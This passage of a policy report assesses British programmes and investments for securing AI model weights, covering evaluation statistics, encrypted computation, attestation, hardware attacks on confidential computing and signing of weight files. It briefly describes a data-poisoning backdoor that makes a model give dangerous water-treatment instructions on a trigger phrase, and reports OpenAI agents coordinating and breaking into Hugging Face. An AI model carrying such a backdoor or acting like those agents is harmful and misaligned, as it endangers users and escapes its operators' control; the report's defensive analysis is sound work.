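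The revenue estimates are less reliable. Participants credited the programme with about £75,000 of extra revenue per company, after KPMG's adjustment for sales taken from competitors. KPMG asked for each company's revenue at a point two years after the programme, which the two latest groups had not yet reached. About 70 per cent of the revenue growth in the survey was therefore forecast by founders, who tend to be optimistic.

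Investment was as concentrated as one would expect. Of the 210 companies Plexal had records for, 34 had raised a total of £112 million since taking part, and the other 176 had raised nothing. KPMG could not tell how much of the money was due to the programme.

KPMG nevertheless put the benefits over ten years at between £98 million and £142 million, against costs of about £4 million. It applied the survey answers to all 311 participants and assumed, for lack of data, that no company would close and lose its gains. But its own records showed that 15 per cent of the companies from two recent years had already dissolved or gone into liquidation. It also credited the programme with everything that each extra employee would produce, although many of those people could have found other jobs because the industry was short of skilled staff.

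KPMG's more cautious calculation leaves out future benefits. On that basis, the programme had produced between £5.6 million and £12.1 million by 2024/25, which is still more than it cost. The programme probably helped some companies grow, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### CyberASAP and its £3.92

CyberASAP takes about 30 university teams a year. They spend the first few weeks working out who might want their invention and the next few testing the idea on possible customers. The teams that pass both stages get a grant, most recently up to about £60,000, to build a working demonstration. One of the groups in 2024/25 worked on problems that industry had chosen, including the security of AI models.

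The programme has already produced a company in that field, Mindgard, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses and took part in 2022/23. The UK government's *Evaluation of CyberASAP* (2025), also by RSM, gives the amount Mindgard has raised as over £9 million in one place and about £3 million in another.

RSM's best-known result is that every £1 spent on CyberASAP generated about £3.92. This is the money that investors and other funders put into the companies that came out of the programme, divided by what the programme cost. Both amounts are in 2024/25 prices:

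£43.9 million ÷ £11.2 million = 3.92

The £3.92 ratio counts money invested in the companies, not their sales, profits or any return to the government. If investors put £5 million into a company that spends all of it and closes, the ratio still goes up. The evaluation's list of companies includes CityDefend, which raised about £2 million and has since dissolved, although another business still licenses its product.

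RSM accepted that some of the money would have come without CyberASAP. Using surveys and case studies, it attributed 70 per cent to the programme, which reduces the result to £2.74. That percentage depends heavily on what a few founders thought would have happened without the programme. In another part of the survey, nine people who had received investment attributed an average of 90 per cent of it to the programme.

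The total again depends on a few companies. KETS Quantum, which develops quantum technology for secure communications, raised over £10 million, about a quarter of the total. Without KETS, the £3.92 would be roughly £3. The five companies RSM lists raised nearly half of the total, using the lower of the two figures for Mindgard. RSM warned that startup results are usually skewed in this way.

By February 2026 the companies had raised £47.4 million, according to IT Security Guru's *UK Government-Backed Cyber Security Programme Alumni Raise £47.4m in Follow-On Investment* (2026). More than 200 projects had taken part, and the 114 that graduated had led to 42 companies. Other businesses had bought three of those companies, and five projects had released their technology for anyone to use. The ministry has promised another £10 million over four years.

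Only 68 per cent of the £47.4 million was private investment. The rest presumably came mostly from public grants. If the private share of the money RSM counted was the same, each £1 of spending was followed by about £2.67 of private investment, of which £1.87 was due to CyberASAP on RSM's 70 per cent estimate. That would still be a respectable result for a small programme, but one of its directors called it "a near four-to-one return on public funding", which most readers would take to mean a much better result.

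RSM gave an even higher ratio for the value of the companies' output. It estimated that they had created 76 extra jobs, worth £8.9 million a year to the economy, and divided this by the programme's average annual cost of £1.4 million to get about 6.35. But the jobs came from eight years of spending. Dividing by the full £11.2 million gives about 80 pence a year for each £1 spent. Even this may be too high, because RSM valued each job at about £117,000 a year, close to the average for the whole British cyber security industry, while most of these companies have fewer than five employees and many have hardly any sales yet.

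### Confidence without a comparison group

RSM had no matched comparison group for CyberASAP. It surveyed 23 people from the first five years and 33 from the next three, interviewed investors and university staff, and sought evidence for and against four claims about the programme. It then turned its judgements into probabilities using Bayes' rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change one's confidence in a claim.

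Each finding gets a factor, which is how likely the finding would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. RSM rated the strongest findings at 75 per cent and 25 per cent, which gives a factor of 3. For the claim that CyberASAP gives researchers the skills to turn an idea into a product, its ratings give factors of 3, 2.31 and 2.4. Starting from even odds,

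3 × 2.31 × 2.4 = 16.6,

so the odds become 16.6 to 1 in favour of the claim. That is a probability of 94 per cent, the same as RSM's published result.

Multiplying the factors is correct only if the three findings are independent, and they probably aren't. They came largely from the same surveys and interviews, and somebody who enjoyed the programme is likely to praise the training, the pitching practice and the other participants. If the three findings amount to one, the factor is 3 and the probability is only 75 per cent. The ratings are also judgements, so the result looks more precise than it is.

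For investment, RSM did have outside figures for comparison. About 59 per cent of CyberASAP's companies had attracted significant funding, compared with 10 to 15 per cent of young university companies in general. Selection probably doesn't explain all of this large difference, but it may explain part of it, because CyberASAP picks researchers who want to start a business and then drops about half of the teams. RSM refused to use outside figures for two of its other claims because of this kind of selection.

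The evidence that CyberASAP leads to new companies is more convincing. Many researchers said they would not have considered starting one without it, and university staff who handle such companies agreed. Academics with secure jobs do not need to start a company, so a year of training and a grant could plausibly lead them to do so, whereas founders who apply to Cyber Runway have often started one already.

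Neither evaluation measured whether customers suffered fewer attacks or less damage from them. KPMG put a value on jobs, revenue and participants' time. RSM counted jobs, investment, products and licences, and wider benefits such as new skills in universities. The omission was hardly the consultants' fault, because the ministry had asked them about companies and growth. RSM's 2023 list of missing targets for Cyber Runway did not mention attacks either.

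Measuring only growth can also make a useful security project look like a failure. The five CyberASAP projects that gave their technology away add nothing to the £3.92 figure unless somebody also invested in them, yet an AI developer could use that technology immediately. Google, a leading AI company, bought GraphicsFuzz, which tests the software that controls graphics chips. RSM's total leaves out some undisclosed sale prices, so this purchase may have added little or nothing to it.

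### What an AI security programme should measure

An evaluator has to measure whether AI developers use the products and whether the products withstand a skilled attacker. Counting thefts of model weights would not work, because few are discovered and better monitoring could raise the number of known thefts.

| Measure | What to count | What not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | AI developers that still use the product on real model weights a year after installing it | Free trials, meetings and letters of interest |
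| Coverage | The share of machines holding the weights that the product protects | Customers that use it only on office laptops |
| Resistance | How often hired attackers get through, and what it costs them | Tests whose rules the supplier wrote |
| Burden | Working time that the developer's researchers lose | The supplier's own estimate |
| Additionality | The difference from similar companies that got no place | Everything a graduate achieves |

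Adoption is the easiest of these to measure because there are so few leading AI developers. An evaluator could ask all of them once a year, in confidence, and publish only the totals. Coverage matters because a product that protects the storage system perfectly has limited use if researchers can copy the weights from another cluster.

RAND's levels can guide the budget for hired attackers when testing resistance. A test at SL3 could cost up to $1 million. CyberASAP spends only about £1.4 million a year on all its teams, so a programme of that size could not test every graduate at SL3. It could start by having two people attack each product for a fortnight, which would expose the worst products, and save the expensive tests for products that a developer seriously wants to use.

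One failed attack is weak evidence that a product is secure. If n independent and equally good attempts all fail, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten attempts this is 26 per cent, and getting it below 5 per cent takes about 60 attempts. Even then the result applies only to attackers like the ones in the test, and a foreign intelligence service may know of a flaw that none of them would find.

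How long a developer keeps a product depends partly on how much it burdens researchers. A developer may accept two extra minutes per experiment but will probably drop a product within a month if it adds two hours.

Measuring additionality requires a fairer comparison than KPMG could make. If 40 good companies apply for 20 places, the programme could choose by lot, so that the accepted and rejected companies differ only by chance. It should require all 40 to agree to a follow-up when they apply, to avoid ending up with only 13 replies. LASR, Britain's AI security research laboratory, could try this in its own startup programmes.

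One year of results would not be enough to distinguish the programme's effect from luck. Suppose AI developers adopt products from six of the 20 companies that got a place and from two of the 20 that did not. That difference, though large, could easily be luck. If the same proportions held for four years, giving 24 of 80 companies against eight of 80, luck would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The ministry would have to keep the programme stable for those four years, but it has usually funded CyberASAP one year at a time.

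## The UK's National Security Strategic Investment Fund and encrypted computation

GCHQ's accelerator mainly gave startups advice, while the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) buys shares in them. NSSIF is the closest British counterpart to In-Q-Tel. It has invested in Duality Technologies, which makes software for analysing data while it stays encrypted. Similar techniques could in principle hide model weights from whoever runs the computers, so Duality is a useful case for judging how NSSIF's investments might help AI developers.

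### Shares, private funds and paid work

The British government proposed the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF) in its autumn 2017 budget and set it up in 2018 jointly with the British Business Bank, a state-owned bank that supports smaller companies. The fund started with £85 million for private venture funds. According to the bank's launch announcement, the aims were to draw private money into security technology and to help government adopt that technology faster.

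When NSSIF invests through a private fund, it is only one of the investors, and the fund's manager chooses the companies. If NSSIF supplies £10 million of a £100 million fund, and the fund buys 10 per cent of a startup, NSSIF indirectly owns 1 per cent of the startup, which gives it almost no influence. To make the arrangement more useful, the government vets the managers and lets the approved ones talk to officials about technologies with both security and commercial uses.

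NSSIF also buys shares directly where there is a strong strategic case, according to the British Business Bank's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund*. A technology minister told Parliament in March 2026 that NSSIF typically joins seed or Series A rounds and tends to take a minority stake without leading the round (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Strategic Investment Fund*, 2026). The lead investor usually negotiates the price and does most of the checks on the company. An investor that rarely leads depends on another investor committing first, which is a drawback for defences that attract few private investors.

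The third kind of support is a paid research and development contract, which NSSIF's *What we do* calls a work programme. Each contract connects a company with government users who test the product and influence its next version. These contracts resemble the development agreements that In-Q-Tel's companies valued more than In-Q-Tel's purchases of their shares. NSSIF also briefs hundreds of policymakers a year on new technology.

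NSSIF is now a partnership between the security and defence agencies and the technology ministry, DSIT. A company, British Technology Investments, makes the investments. The company's chief investment officer reports to NSSIF's chief executive and through them to the ministry's top civil servant, according to DSIT's job advertisement *Chief Investment Officer*. The British Business Bank remains a close partner, but NSSIF is also looking for private funds outside the bank's remit, according to DSIT's *Senior Fund of Funds Manager (National Security Strategic Investment Fund)*.

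The ministry therefore controls NSSIF more closely than the CIA was meant to control In-Q-Tel. NSSIF also pays less. The advertised salary for its chief investment officer is £130,000 to £165,000, while In-Q-Tel's chief executive earns about $2 million. The jobs are not the same, but a private fund could easily outbid NSSIF for a good investor.

### How much money there is

By June 2023 NSSIF had committed £220 million to private funds backed by the British Business Bank. Those funds had invested £92 million of it in 217 companies, an average of about £424,000 each, according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament. Venture funds normally collect their investors' money over several years, so the rest was not necessarily idle.

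Private investors put £718 million into the same companies, or £7.80 for each £1 from NSSIF. In-Q-Tel has claimed a far higher ratio, $40 for each $1 it invests, but neither figure measures how much of the private money would have been invested anyway.

The same answer breaks down the £92 million by field, with twelve fields in all. Data analytics and AI received £28.6 million, financial technology £21.7 million and cyber security £14 million. Quantum technology received £2.1 million, and sensors, new materials and power sources together received £2.9 million. The managers apparently preferred software companies with many potential customers, as one would expect of private investors. Shielding, tamper detection and the other hardware that SL5 requires would probably have fallen into the smaller categories.

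Published figures for NSSIF measure different things, and it is easy to mix them up.

| What the figure measures | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Launch programme for private funds | £85 million | From 2018 |
| Money promised to private funds | £220 million | Up to June 2023 |
| Part of that money invested in companies | £92 million | Up to June 2023 |
| Shares bought directly | £8.6 million | 2024-25 |
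| Money committed for investments | £14.9 million | 2024-25 |
| Money available to invest | Up to £330 million | 2026-27 to 2029-30 |

The £330 million comes from the 2025 spending review, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2025). It averages £82.5 million a year. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, from October 2025, a Treasury minister said officials were still working out how to run the larger fund. According to the job advertisements, NSSIF could invest up to £100 million a year, which would make it about as large as In-Q-Tel.

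DSIT's accounts for 2025-26 suggest that this growth will be sudden. They include a line for capital spending by public bodies that hold shares. Its figure for 2024-25 is £8.6 million, the same amount that NSSIF invested directly, so the line probably describes NSSIF, although the accounts do not label it that way. If it does, NSSIF's net investment in 2025-26 was minus £2.2 million, presumably because it received more from selling shares than it spent on new ones. The plan for 2026-27 is £60 million, compared with a total of about £46 million over the previous five years.

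A fund that grows this fast may struggle to find enough good companies, and joining large rounds in popular ones would be the easiest way to meet its spending target. But the growth also gives NSSIF a chance to fund security hardware that it could hardly have afforded before. NSSIF's *Our priorities* lists AI security and semiconductors among the fields it wants to invest in.

### What outsiders can find out

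In March 2026, the minister said that NSSIF's website gives details of "many of the companies" it has invested in, which implies that some holdings are missing. A few months earlier, another answer on Parallel Parliament had said, without that qualification, that the website gives details of the portfolio. British Technology Investments, the company that makes the investments, has no website, according to the government's page on *British Technology Investments Ltd*.

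An AI developer can still learn more about a British supplier's owners than about an American one's. Private companies in Britain must list their shareholders in a public register, so a search should reveal a direct stake held by British Technology Investments even if NSSIF never announced it. If the money reached the supplier through a private fund, the register would show only the fund's name. The register also doesn't list the shareholders of foreign companies such as Duality.

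Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of NSSIF like those of In-Q-Tel and Cyber Runway. An internal review has examined how NSSIF invests, and the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, has made recommendations about its records. DSIT's job advertisement *Head of Investment Operations (National Security Strategic Investment Fund)* mentions both because the person hired will have to act on them.

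The advertisement also contains NSSIF's main claims about its results. The fund says it has invested directly in more than 25 companies, five of which became worth over $1 billion, and in funds run by more than 20 managers. It also says that 41 per cent of its more than 50 work programmes led to adoption by security or defence customers and to contracts.

The 41 per cent figure, or roughly 20 successful programmes, is the most interesting because it concerns use by agencies and not just money raised. About a quarter of the companies that In-Q-Tel and the Army's OnPoint fund backed later won government contracts, but comparing the two rates is unfair to those funds because every NSSIF work programme starts with a government user who has a reason to be interested. The advertisement does not explain who counted the adoptions or how long the customers kept the products, so the 20 might include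 a product that an agency dropped after six months.

The advertisement says NSSIF attracted over £600 million in private money, less than the £718 million that the parliamentary answer gave for June 2023. The total can't have fallen since then, so the two figures must count different investments. Anyone publishing an evaluation would have to settle such questions before estimating what NSSIF achieved.

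### Duality's investment and its products

Duality, an American company with Israeli roots, is an unusual investment for NSSIF, which invests mainly in Britain. NSSIF's announcement does not give the sum, the size of the stake or the date of the deal. It came as Duality was starting to supply working systems to security and defence customers, so the money arrived after the riskiest stage, when private investors may also have been willing to invest. NSSIF's introductions to British agencies could be worth more to Duality than its cash.

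The company helps organisations work together on data they cannot show each other. For example, suppose the police want to know whether a suspect has an account at a certain bank, but do not want the bank's staff to learn the suspect's name. The police encrypt the name and send it to the bank. The bank's computer searches its records without decrypting the name and returns an answer that only the police can read.

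An agreement with IBM may bring Duality closer to AI. *IBM, Duality Partner on Sovereign AI Data Controls* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the companies plan to combine Duality's privacy technology with IBM's controls for "sovereign" systems, which a country or organisation keeps under its own control. The obvious market is customers who use AI on secret data. However, a product can do very well at protecting a customer's questions from the company that runs a model without protecting the model's weights at all.

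Duality uses several techniques, including homomorphic encryption and confidential computing. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Confidential computing decrypts the data, but only inside a protected area of the hardware.

### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

A small example shows how homomorphic encryption is possible. Suppose a customer wants an untrusted computer to add and multiply the digits 3 and 2. Her secret key is the number 10,007. To encrypt a digit, she adds a random multiple of 10 and then a random multiple of the key:

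3 + 40 + (12 × 10,007) = 120,127

2 + 50 + (7 × 10,007) = 70,101

She sends only the two results. The computer does not know the key or the original digits, but it can still do the arithmetic:

120,127 + 70,101 = 190,228

120,127 × 70,101 = 8,421,022,827

To decrypt an answer, the customer divides it by 10,007, takes the remainder and keeps its last digit. The first answer leaves a remainder of 95, so the sum is 5. The second leaves 2,236, so the product is 6. Both are correct, and the computer never had the unencrypted digits or answers.

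This is a miniature version of a method published in 2010 by four cryptographers, including Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who later co-founded Duality. With numbers this small, an attacker could find the key by trying every possibility, so real systems use far larger ones.

The random multiples of 10, called noise, hide the digits, but they also limit how long the calculation can be. The noisy digits were 43 and 52, and their product was 2,236. Suppose the computer now multiplies that product by an encrypted 1, whose noisy value is 61. The answer should still be 6, but 2,236 × 61 is 136,396, which is larger than the key, 10,007. Dividing by the key leaves a remainder of 6,305, so the customer would get its last digit, 5, instead of 6.

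In 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry found a way to reduce the noise partway through a calculation, by having the computer run the decryption procedure while everything stays encrypted. This makes calculations of any length possible, and encryption methods that allow them are called fully homomorphic. The noise reduction takes a lot of computing, and running a large AI model requires it many times.

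### The cost for a large model

A language model mostly multiplies and adds, so it can run on encrypted numbers. Researchers approximate its other operations using multiplication and addition. The model can then process encrypted text, but this is slow. THOR, a research system from 2025, took about ten minutes on one data-centre chip to process 128 encrypted tokens with BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights. The same chip can do this in a few thousandths of a second without encryption.

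Later systems are faster. In early 2026, the Cachemir paper reported just under 100 seconds per token for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours. An ordinary service that produces 50 tokens a second would finish in six seconds, so the encrypted version is about 5,000 times slower.

Special chips might eventually make up much of the difference. A chip 1,000 times faster would produce the eight-hour answer in 30 seconds, which some customers with very sensitive questions might accept. But a model with a trillion weights has 125 times as many as this one, so if computing time rose in proportion, an answer would take about an hour even on the special chip.

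Both systems also encrypt only the user's text, leaving the weights unencrypted on the server, where a thief could copy them. To protect the weights, the developer would have to encrypt them too, which would make each multiplication take more computation and the weight file much larger. In the example above, encryption turned a single digit into a six-digit number.

A developer that could afford homomorphic encryption would get very strong protection, because a data centre could run the model without having a readable copy. The developer would still have to decrypt every answer with its secret key before sending it to the customer. Someone who stole both that key and the encrypted weights would have the whole model, so the key would need nearly as much protection as the weights do now. For frontier AI, the technique is still being researched and is a poor choice for any developer that needs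 protection in the next few years.

### How the hardware earns the key

Confidential computing is already fast enough, usually slowing a large model by only a few per cent, because the chip works on unencrypted data inside the protected area. Before loading the weights, the developer needs evidence that this area is genuine and contains the right program, which a procedure called attestation provides.

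Suppose a developer wants to run its model in a rented data centre. It sends the encrypted weights there and keeps the decryption key on a key server in its own building. The data centre's machine loads a program into its protected area to run the model. The processor then calculates a fingerprint of the program, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one character.

The key server sends the machine a random number. The processor puts this number and the fingerprint into a report and signs the report with a secret key unique to that processor. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The key server uses a certificate from the processor's manufacturer to check that the signature came from a real processor. AI chips that support confidential computing produce similar reports about themselves.

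If the signatures are valid and the fingerprint matches a version the developer has approved, the key server releases the decryption key, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it. The program then decrypts the weights and starts work. If somebody has installed a different program, the fingerprint does not match and the weights stay encrypted.

With encrypted computation, a stolen drive or an old backup is useless to a thief. A hacker who takes over the data centre's management software can switch the machine off but should not be able to read its protected memory. The developer no longer has to trust every administrator at the company that owns the data centre.

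Attestation proves which program is running but doesn't prove that the program is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, that user can take the weights even when the hardware works as designed. An employee who can add fingerprints to the approved list can also approve a program that copies the weights. The developer should therefore require a second person to agree to every change to the list, and keep the program small enough for experts to inspect.

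### Attackers who can reach the machine

Several groups of researchers broke these protections in 2025 by attaching their own equipment to a server. One attack, Battering RAM, used a device that cost about $50 to make and sat between the processor and its memory. It defeated both Intel's and AMD's protections on servers with an older type of memory.

TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, worked on newer memory as well, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processors encrypted everything they wrote to memory, but the researchers recovered secret signing keys from patterns in the encrypted data. With such a key, they could forge reports that appeared to come from a genuine protected machine. They also showed that the same weakness could undermine Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips, because it depends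 partly on the main processor.

Forged reports are a serious problem because the thief may not need to touch the developer's machines. The thief could buy a server of the same type, recover its signing key in a private laboratory and then request the weights from the developer's key server. A key server that accepts any genuine processor would send them. The developer can prevent this by keeping a list of the individual processors it uses and refusing all others, but then the machines on that list need good physical protection.

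RAND's budget for an amateur attacker is also $1,000, but these attacks took specialists with a detailed knowledge of processors and access to an open machine. The price of the equipment would not stop a foreign intelligence agency, which can hire such specialists and get access by bribing a technician or intercepting a server during delivery.

Intel and AMD responded that their products were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is consistent with what they had promised, but a customer who reads only that the machine's operator cannot see the data may expect more protection. Chipmakers could probably fix some of the weaknesses with stronger memory encryption, though this would reduce speed, and most servers already in use would not get the fix until they were replaced.

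Some attacks do not require physical access to the machine. In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, published StackWarp, which lets someone who controls the host machine's software attack its AMD processor. AMD had already issued a fix. Flaws like this are easier to repair than those that require physical access to exploit, but the developer has to install each fix promptly and configure its key server to refuse machines that lack it.

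### Which thefts these products would stop

The table compares the two techniques, assuming that the developer uses them correctly and, for homomorphic encryption, that it also encrypts the weights and that someone finds a way to make it fast enough.

| Threat | Confidential computing | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the weights from storage | Stops it if the key is elsewhere | Stops it if the key is elsewhere |
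| A hacker controls the data centre's software | Usually stops it | Stops it |
| A technician attaches equipment to a server | Not reliable | Stops it |
| The program that runs the model has a flaw | Does not stop a leak | The leak contains only encrypted weights |
| An employee misuses the decryption key | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| A thief copies the weights during training | Helps if the training machines support it | Far too slow to use |
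| A competitor distils the model from its answers | No effect | No effect |
| A spy steals research ideas | No effect | No effect |

Confidential computing is therefore worth having now, especially against remote hackers. It is weakest in rented data centres, where the developer most needs it, because other people control physical access and hire the technicians. A developer facing state attackers would still need guards, tamper detection and a limit on outgoing data.

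NSSIF's investment can help Duality make confidential computing easier to use, but it can't fix the processors that confidential computing relies on. A few large American companies make those, and they don't need a British fund's money. A better use of NSSIF's larger budget might be to invest in a startup that makes tamper-detecting enclosures for servers, with a work programme in which government specialists try to open them without being detected. British agencies that run AI on secret data would want the same enclosures, so NSSIF would not have to justify the investment by AI companies' needs alone.

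## The UK's AI security laboratory and its call on secure AI infrastructure

In November 2024 the British government launched the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which, unlike GCHQ's accelerator and NSSIF, was designed specifically for AI. LASR runs accelerator-style programmes for AI security startups and funds university research. Fourteen months after the launch, the government asked industry how to protect model weights and the machines that hold them. Some of the same agencies are behind both efforts, but LASR's startups mostly help organisations that use AI, while the later request is about sophisticated attackers stealing or sabotaging the most valuable models.

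### Who runs LASR and who pays

Pat McFadden, a senior minister, announced LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024. LASR (2024) put the laboratory's government funding at £8.2 million, drawn from a cross-government fund for security projects. That is roughly $10 million, about what RAND assumes a leading state agency might spend on one standard operation.

The academic partners are the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Plexal, which also ran GCHQ's accelerator in its later years, deals with companies. GCHQ and the NCSC are among the government partners, but LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists the government partners only as "HM Government", so a founder would have to ask which agencies might see a product.

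LASR covers threats to and from AI systems, so its research can range from model theft to cyber attacks that use AI. It also wants to turn some findings into "dual-use tools", which could be used for attack as well as defence.

The government wanted others to add to its £8.2 million. *Laboratory for AI Security Research to drive innovation in UK national security* (Horton, 2024) reported that the programme was looking for both public and private input. TechRound also reported that NATO members were invited, as was the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

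Cisco, the American maker of network equipment and security software, became LASR's first technology partner in 2025. It has since supported two of the three startup programmes, partly by providing mentors. Plexal announced the partnership without saying how much Cisco would pay, so outsiders can't tell how much private money the £8.2 million has attracted.

Cisco also has some influence over what the startups work on. One problem in the first programme it supported drew on its own project for connecting AI agents. This is useful for a startup that hopes to sell to Cisco or its customers. But most of those customers are ordinary businesses and public bodies, and a sponsor like Cisco has little reason to steer startups towards the needs of a few frontier AI developers.

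### Three short programmes

LASR opened applications for its first startup programme, Validate, on 30 December 2024 (LASR, 2024). The programme lasted six weeks and focused on customers in finance, telecoms, defence and national security, according to Plexal's *LASR Validate begins*. The startups learned about those customers' problems and could propose a proof of concept, a small trial to show that an idea works.

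Of the six companies in Validate, eCora comes closest to protecting model weights. It uses confidential computing to put a program into a sealed container that can run on a machine the program's owner doesn't trust. LASR describes the container as a black box that neither users nor hackers can see into. That may be true if a hacker controls only the machine's software, but TEE.fail showed that the description is too generous if the attacker can open the server.

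The second programme, in 2025, was about AI agents. LASR (2025) set three problems. The first was how agents from different organisations can find and recognise one another. If a hospital's purchasing agent contacts a supplier's agent, for instance, it has to verify that the other agent is not an impostor. The second was how to let an agent look up confidential documents without giving it access to files it is not authorised to read. The third was how to secure the software that launches agents and gives them permissions.

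Work on the third problem would probably benefit a frontier developer most. OpenAI's agents easily found one another before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company had difficulty keeping them apart.

Plexal planned ten weeks for this programme and promised funding, mentoring and access to tools. In its account of the programme, LASR does not name the companies that took part or report any test results.

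The third programme ran from 23 February to 17 April 2026 and covered the AI supply chain, the models, data and software that an organisation gets from others. LASR's *AI Supply Chain Security* called for ways to secure AI on small devices such as sensors and drones, to check where a model came from, and to detect changes in its behaviour during use. The main intended users were operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks. Only companies headquartered in Britain could apply, and applications were open for just over two weeks in December.

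The chosen companies received money, advice from Cisco and LASR, free desks in London and a final demonstration day. LASR also offered a test harness, a ready-made set-up in which each company could try out its product. The harness would be more useful to customers if LASR published the test results.

Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* names the three companies in this programme. The table lists them with the six from Validate. The last column is a judgement based on what each company sells.

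| Company | Programme | Product | Use in protecting a frontier developer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeris-UK | Validate | Simulations that look for weak points in a system | Indirect, when planning defences |
| eCora | Validate | Sealed containers for programs on untrusted machines | Direct, against remote hackers |
| Fendr | Validate | Software that stops staff leaking data into AI tools | Little, though it might catch leaked research ideas |
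| Fuzzy Labs | Validate | Open-source tools for putting AI models into service | Little |
| Pytilia | Validate | Software that learns which of an AI model's alerts are false | Little |
| Syncrosis | Validate | An intelligence platform that blocks malicious inputs to AI | Little |
| Mind Foundry | Supply chain | AI that interprets sensor data for defence | Little |
| Secure Agentics | Supply chain | Software that monitors AI agents and intervenes | Direct, against the developer's own agents |
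| Tikos Technologies | Supply chain | Software that inspects a model's inner workings for flaws | Indirect, by finding signs of sabotage |

These are probably sensible choices for a programme about using AI safely. Six to ten weeks is also long enough to adapt software and show it to a customer. But a developer facing state attackers needs new chips or tamper-proof enclosures more than software, and those take far longer to develop.

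### How a signature protects a weight file

One of the projects LASR suggested for the supply-chain programme was a way to sign model weights. It cited cars, in which a control unit can check the manufacturer's signature on its software before running it.

Suppose a water company downloads a model from a website that hosts models for many developers. An attacker who has broken into the website could change some of the model's weights. The company would have no easy way to notice, because the altered file could have the same name and size, and the model might still answer almost every question correctly.

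To prevent this, the developer calculates a fingerprint of the weight file and combines the fingerprint with a private key, which only the developer has, to produce a signature. The developer publishes the signature next to the file and also publishes a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them.

A tiny model with four weights, 4, 9, 2 and 10, is enough to show the arithmetic. As a simple fingerprint, the developer multiplies each weight by its position in the file, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 55:

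(1 × 4) + (2 × 9) + (3 × 2) + (4 × 10) = 68, which leaves 13.

The developer's private key is 27. To sign the fingerprint, the developer raises it to the power of the private key and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 55. Dividing 13²⁷ by 55 leaves a remainder of 7, so the signature is 7.

The public key is 3, together with the number 55. The water company raises the signature to the power of 3:

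7³ = 343 = (6 × 55) + 13.

The remainder is 13, which matches the fingerprint the company calculates from the file it downloaded, so the file is the one the developer signed.

If the attacker changed the third weight from 2 to 5, the company would calculate a fingerprint of 22. The signature would still give 13, so the company would reject the file. To get the altered file accepted, the attacker would need a signature that gives 22, and making one requires the private key.

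With numbers this small, the attacker could still succeed, because anyone who notices that 55 is 5 × 11 can work out the private key from the public one. Real keys of this type use numbers with more than 600 digits, which are far harder to factor. The simple fingerprint is also easy to fool, since raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves it at 13. Real fingerprint functions make it practically impossible to find a second file with the same fingerprint.

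Signing works for very large models too. A computer that reads two gigabytes a second would need 13 minutes to calculate the fingerprint of Kimi K3, and 32 computers splitting the file could finish in under half a minute. The signature is at most a few thousand bytes.

Free software for signing model files already exists, so a startup would add little by writing more of it. The comparison with cars suggests it would be more useful to build hardware that loads weights only if their signature is valid. An operator in a hurry can skip a check that only policy requires, and an intruder who controls the computer can fake a "valid" result.

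### What a valid signature leaves out

A signature shows that the file has not changed since the developer signed it, but it can't reveal earlier tampering. Suppose an attacker had put a few hundred misleading documents on the internet, and the developer had collected them with the rest of its training data. The model might behave normally until somebody types a certain phrase, and then give dangerous instructions for treating the water. If the developer didn't know about this backdoor, it would sign the weights and the water company's check would succeed.

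The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, distinguishes this kind of data poisoning from direct changes to a model's weights. A signature can reveal direct changes made after signing, but not data poisoning. Finding a backdoor requires testing the model's behaviour or inspecting its inner workings. Tikos offers the second, but an inspection can also miss a backdoor because the inspector does not know which phrase to look for.

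Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. An attacker can also replace a model with an older version that the developer signed before finding a serious flaw, unless the user's system keeps track of version numbers. When a user legitimately adjusts a model for a particular job, the weights change and the old signature no longer matches. LASR therefore asked for ways to prove that one model came from another, so that each organisation along the chain could vouch for its own changes.

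Signing also does not keep weights secret. A spy who copies a signed file gets a working model and can use the signature to confirm that it is genuine. A frontier developer still needs signatures to guard against sabotage, especially if it runs the same model on thousands of machines.

### The January 2026 call

DSIT, AISI and the NCSC are running a joint research programme on how to protect the computers that develop and run advanced AI. On 29 January 2026 they published a call for information to help plan it. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) lists four possible results of a successful attack:

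- the theft of models, including their weights
- the exposure of sensitive data
- changes to how a system behaves, or disruption of its service
- damage to systems and their security by AI agents that are already at work inside them

In the call, the government asked companies and researchers which attacks worried them most, how they defended against them and where those defences fell short. It also asked which new technologies might help and, for each one, how soon it would be ready, how much it would slow down AI systems, whether developers could add it to existing data centres, and what tests would give people confidence in it.

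Other questions concerned who would buy better protection and how much investment the threat justified. If only frontier developers were likely to buy it, a startup might have fewer than ten customers, and the government might have to become one itself.

The programme may look into eight research areas, all of which have something to offer a frontier developer.

| Research area | What it could do for model weights |
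|---|---|
| Controlled links between systems | Limit what passes between machines that hold weights and less trusted ones |
| Trusted computing | Prove that each machine is running only approved software and weights |
| Digital rights management | Make weights harder to copy without permission |
| Confidential computing | Hide weights in use, even from someone who measures a chip's timing or power use |
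| Advanced cryptography | Let computers work with weights or data while exposing less of them |
| Monitoring of links between chips | Detect an intruder who moves weights through the data centre's fastest connections |
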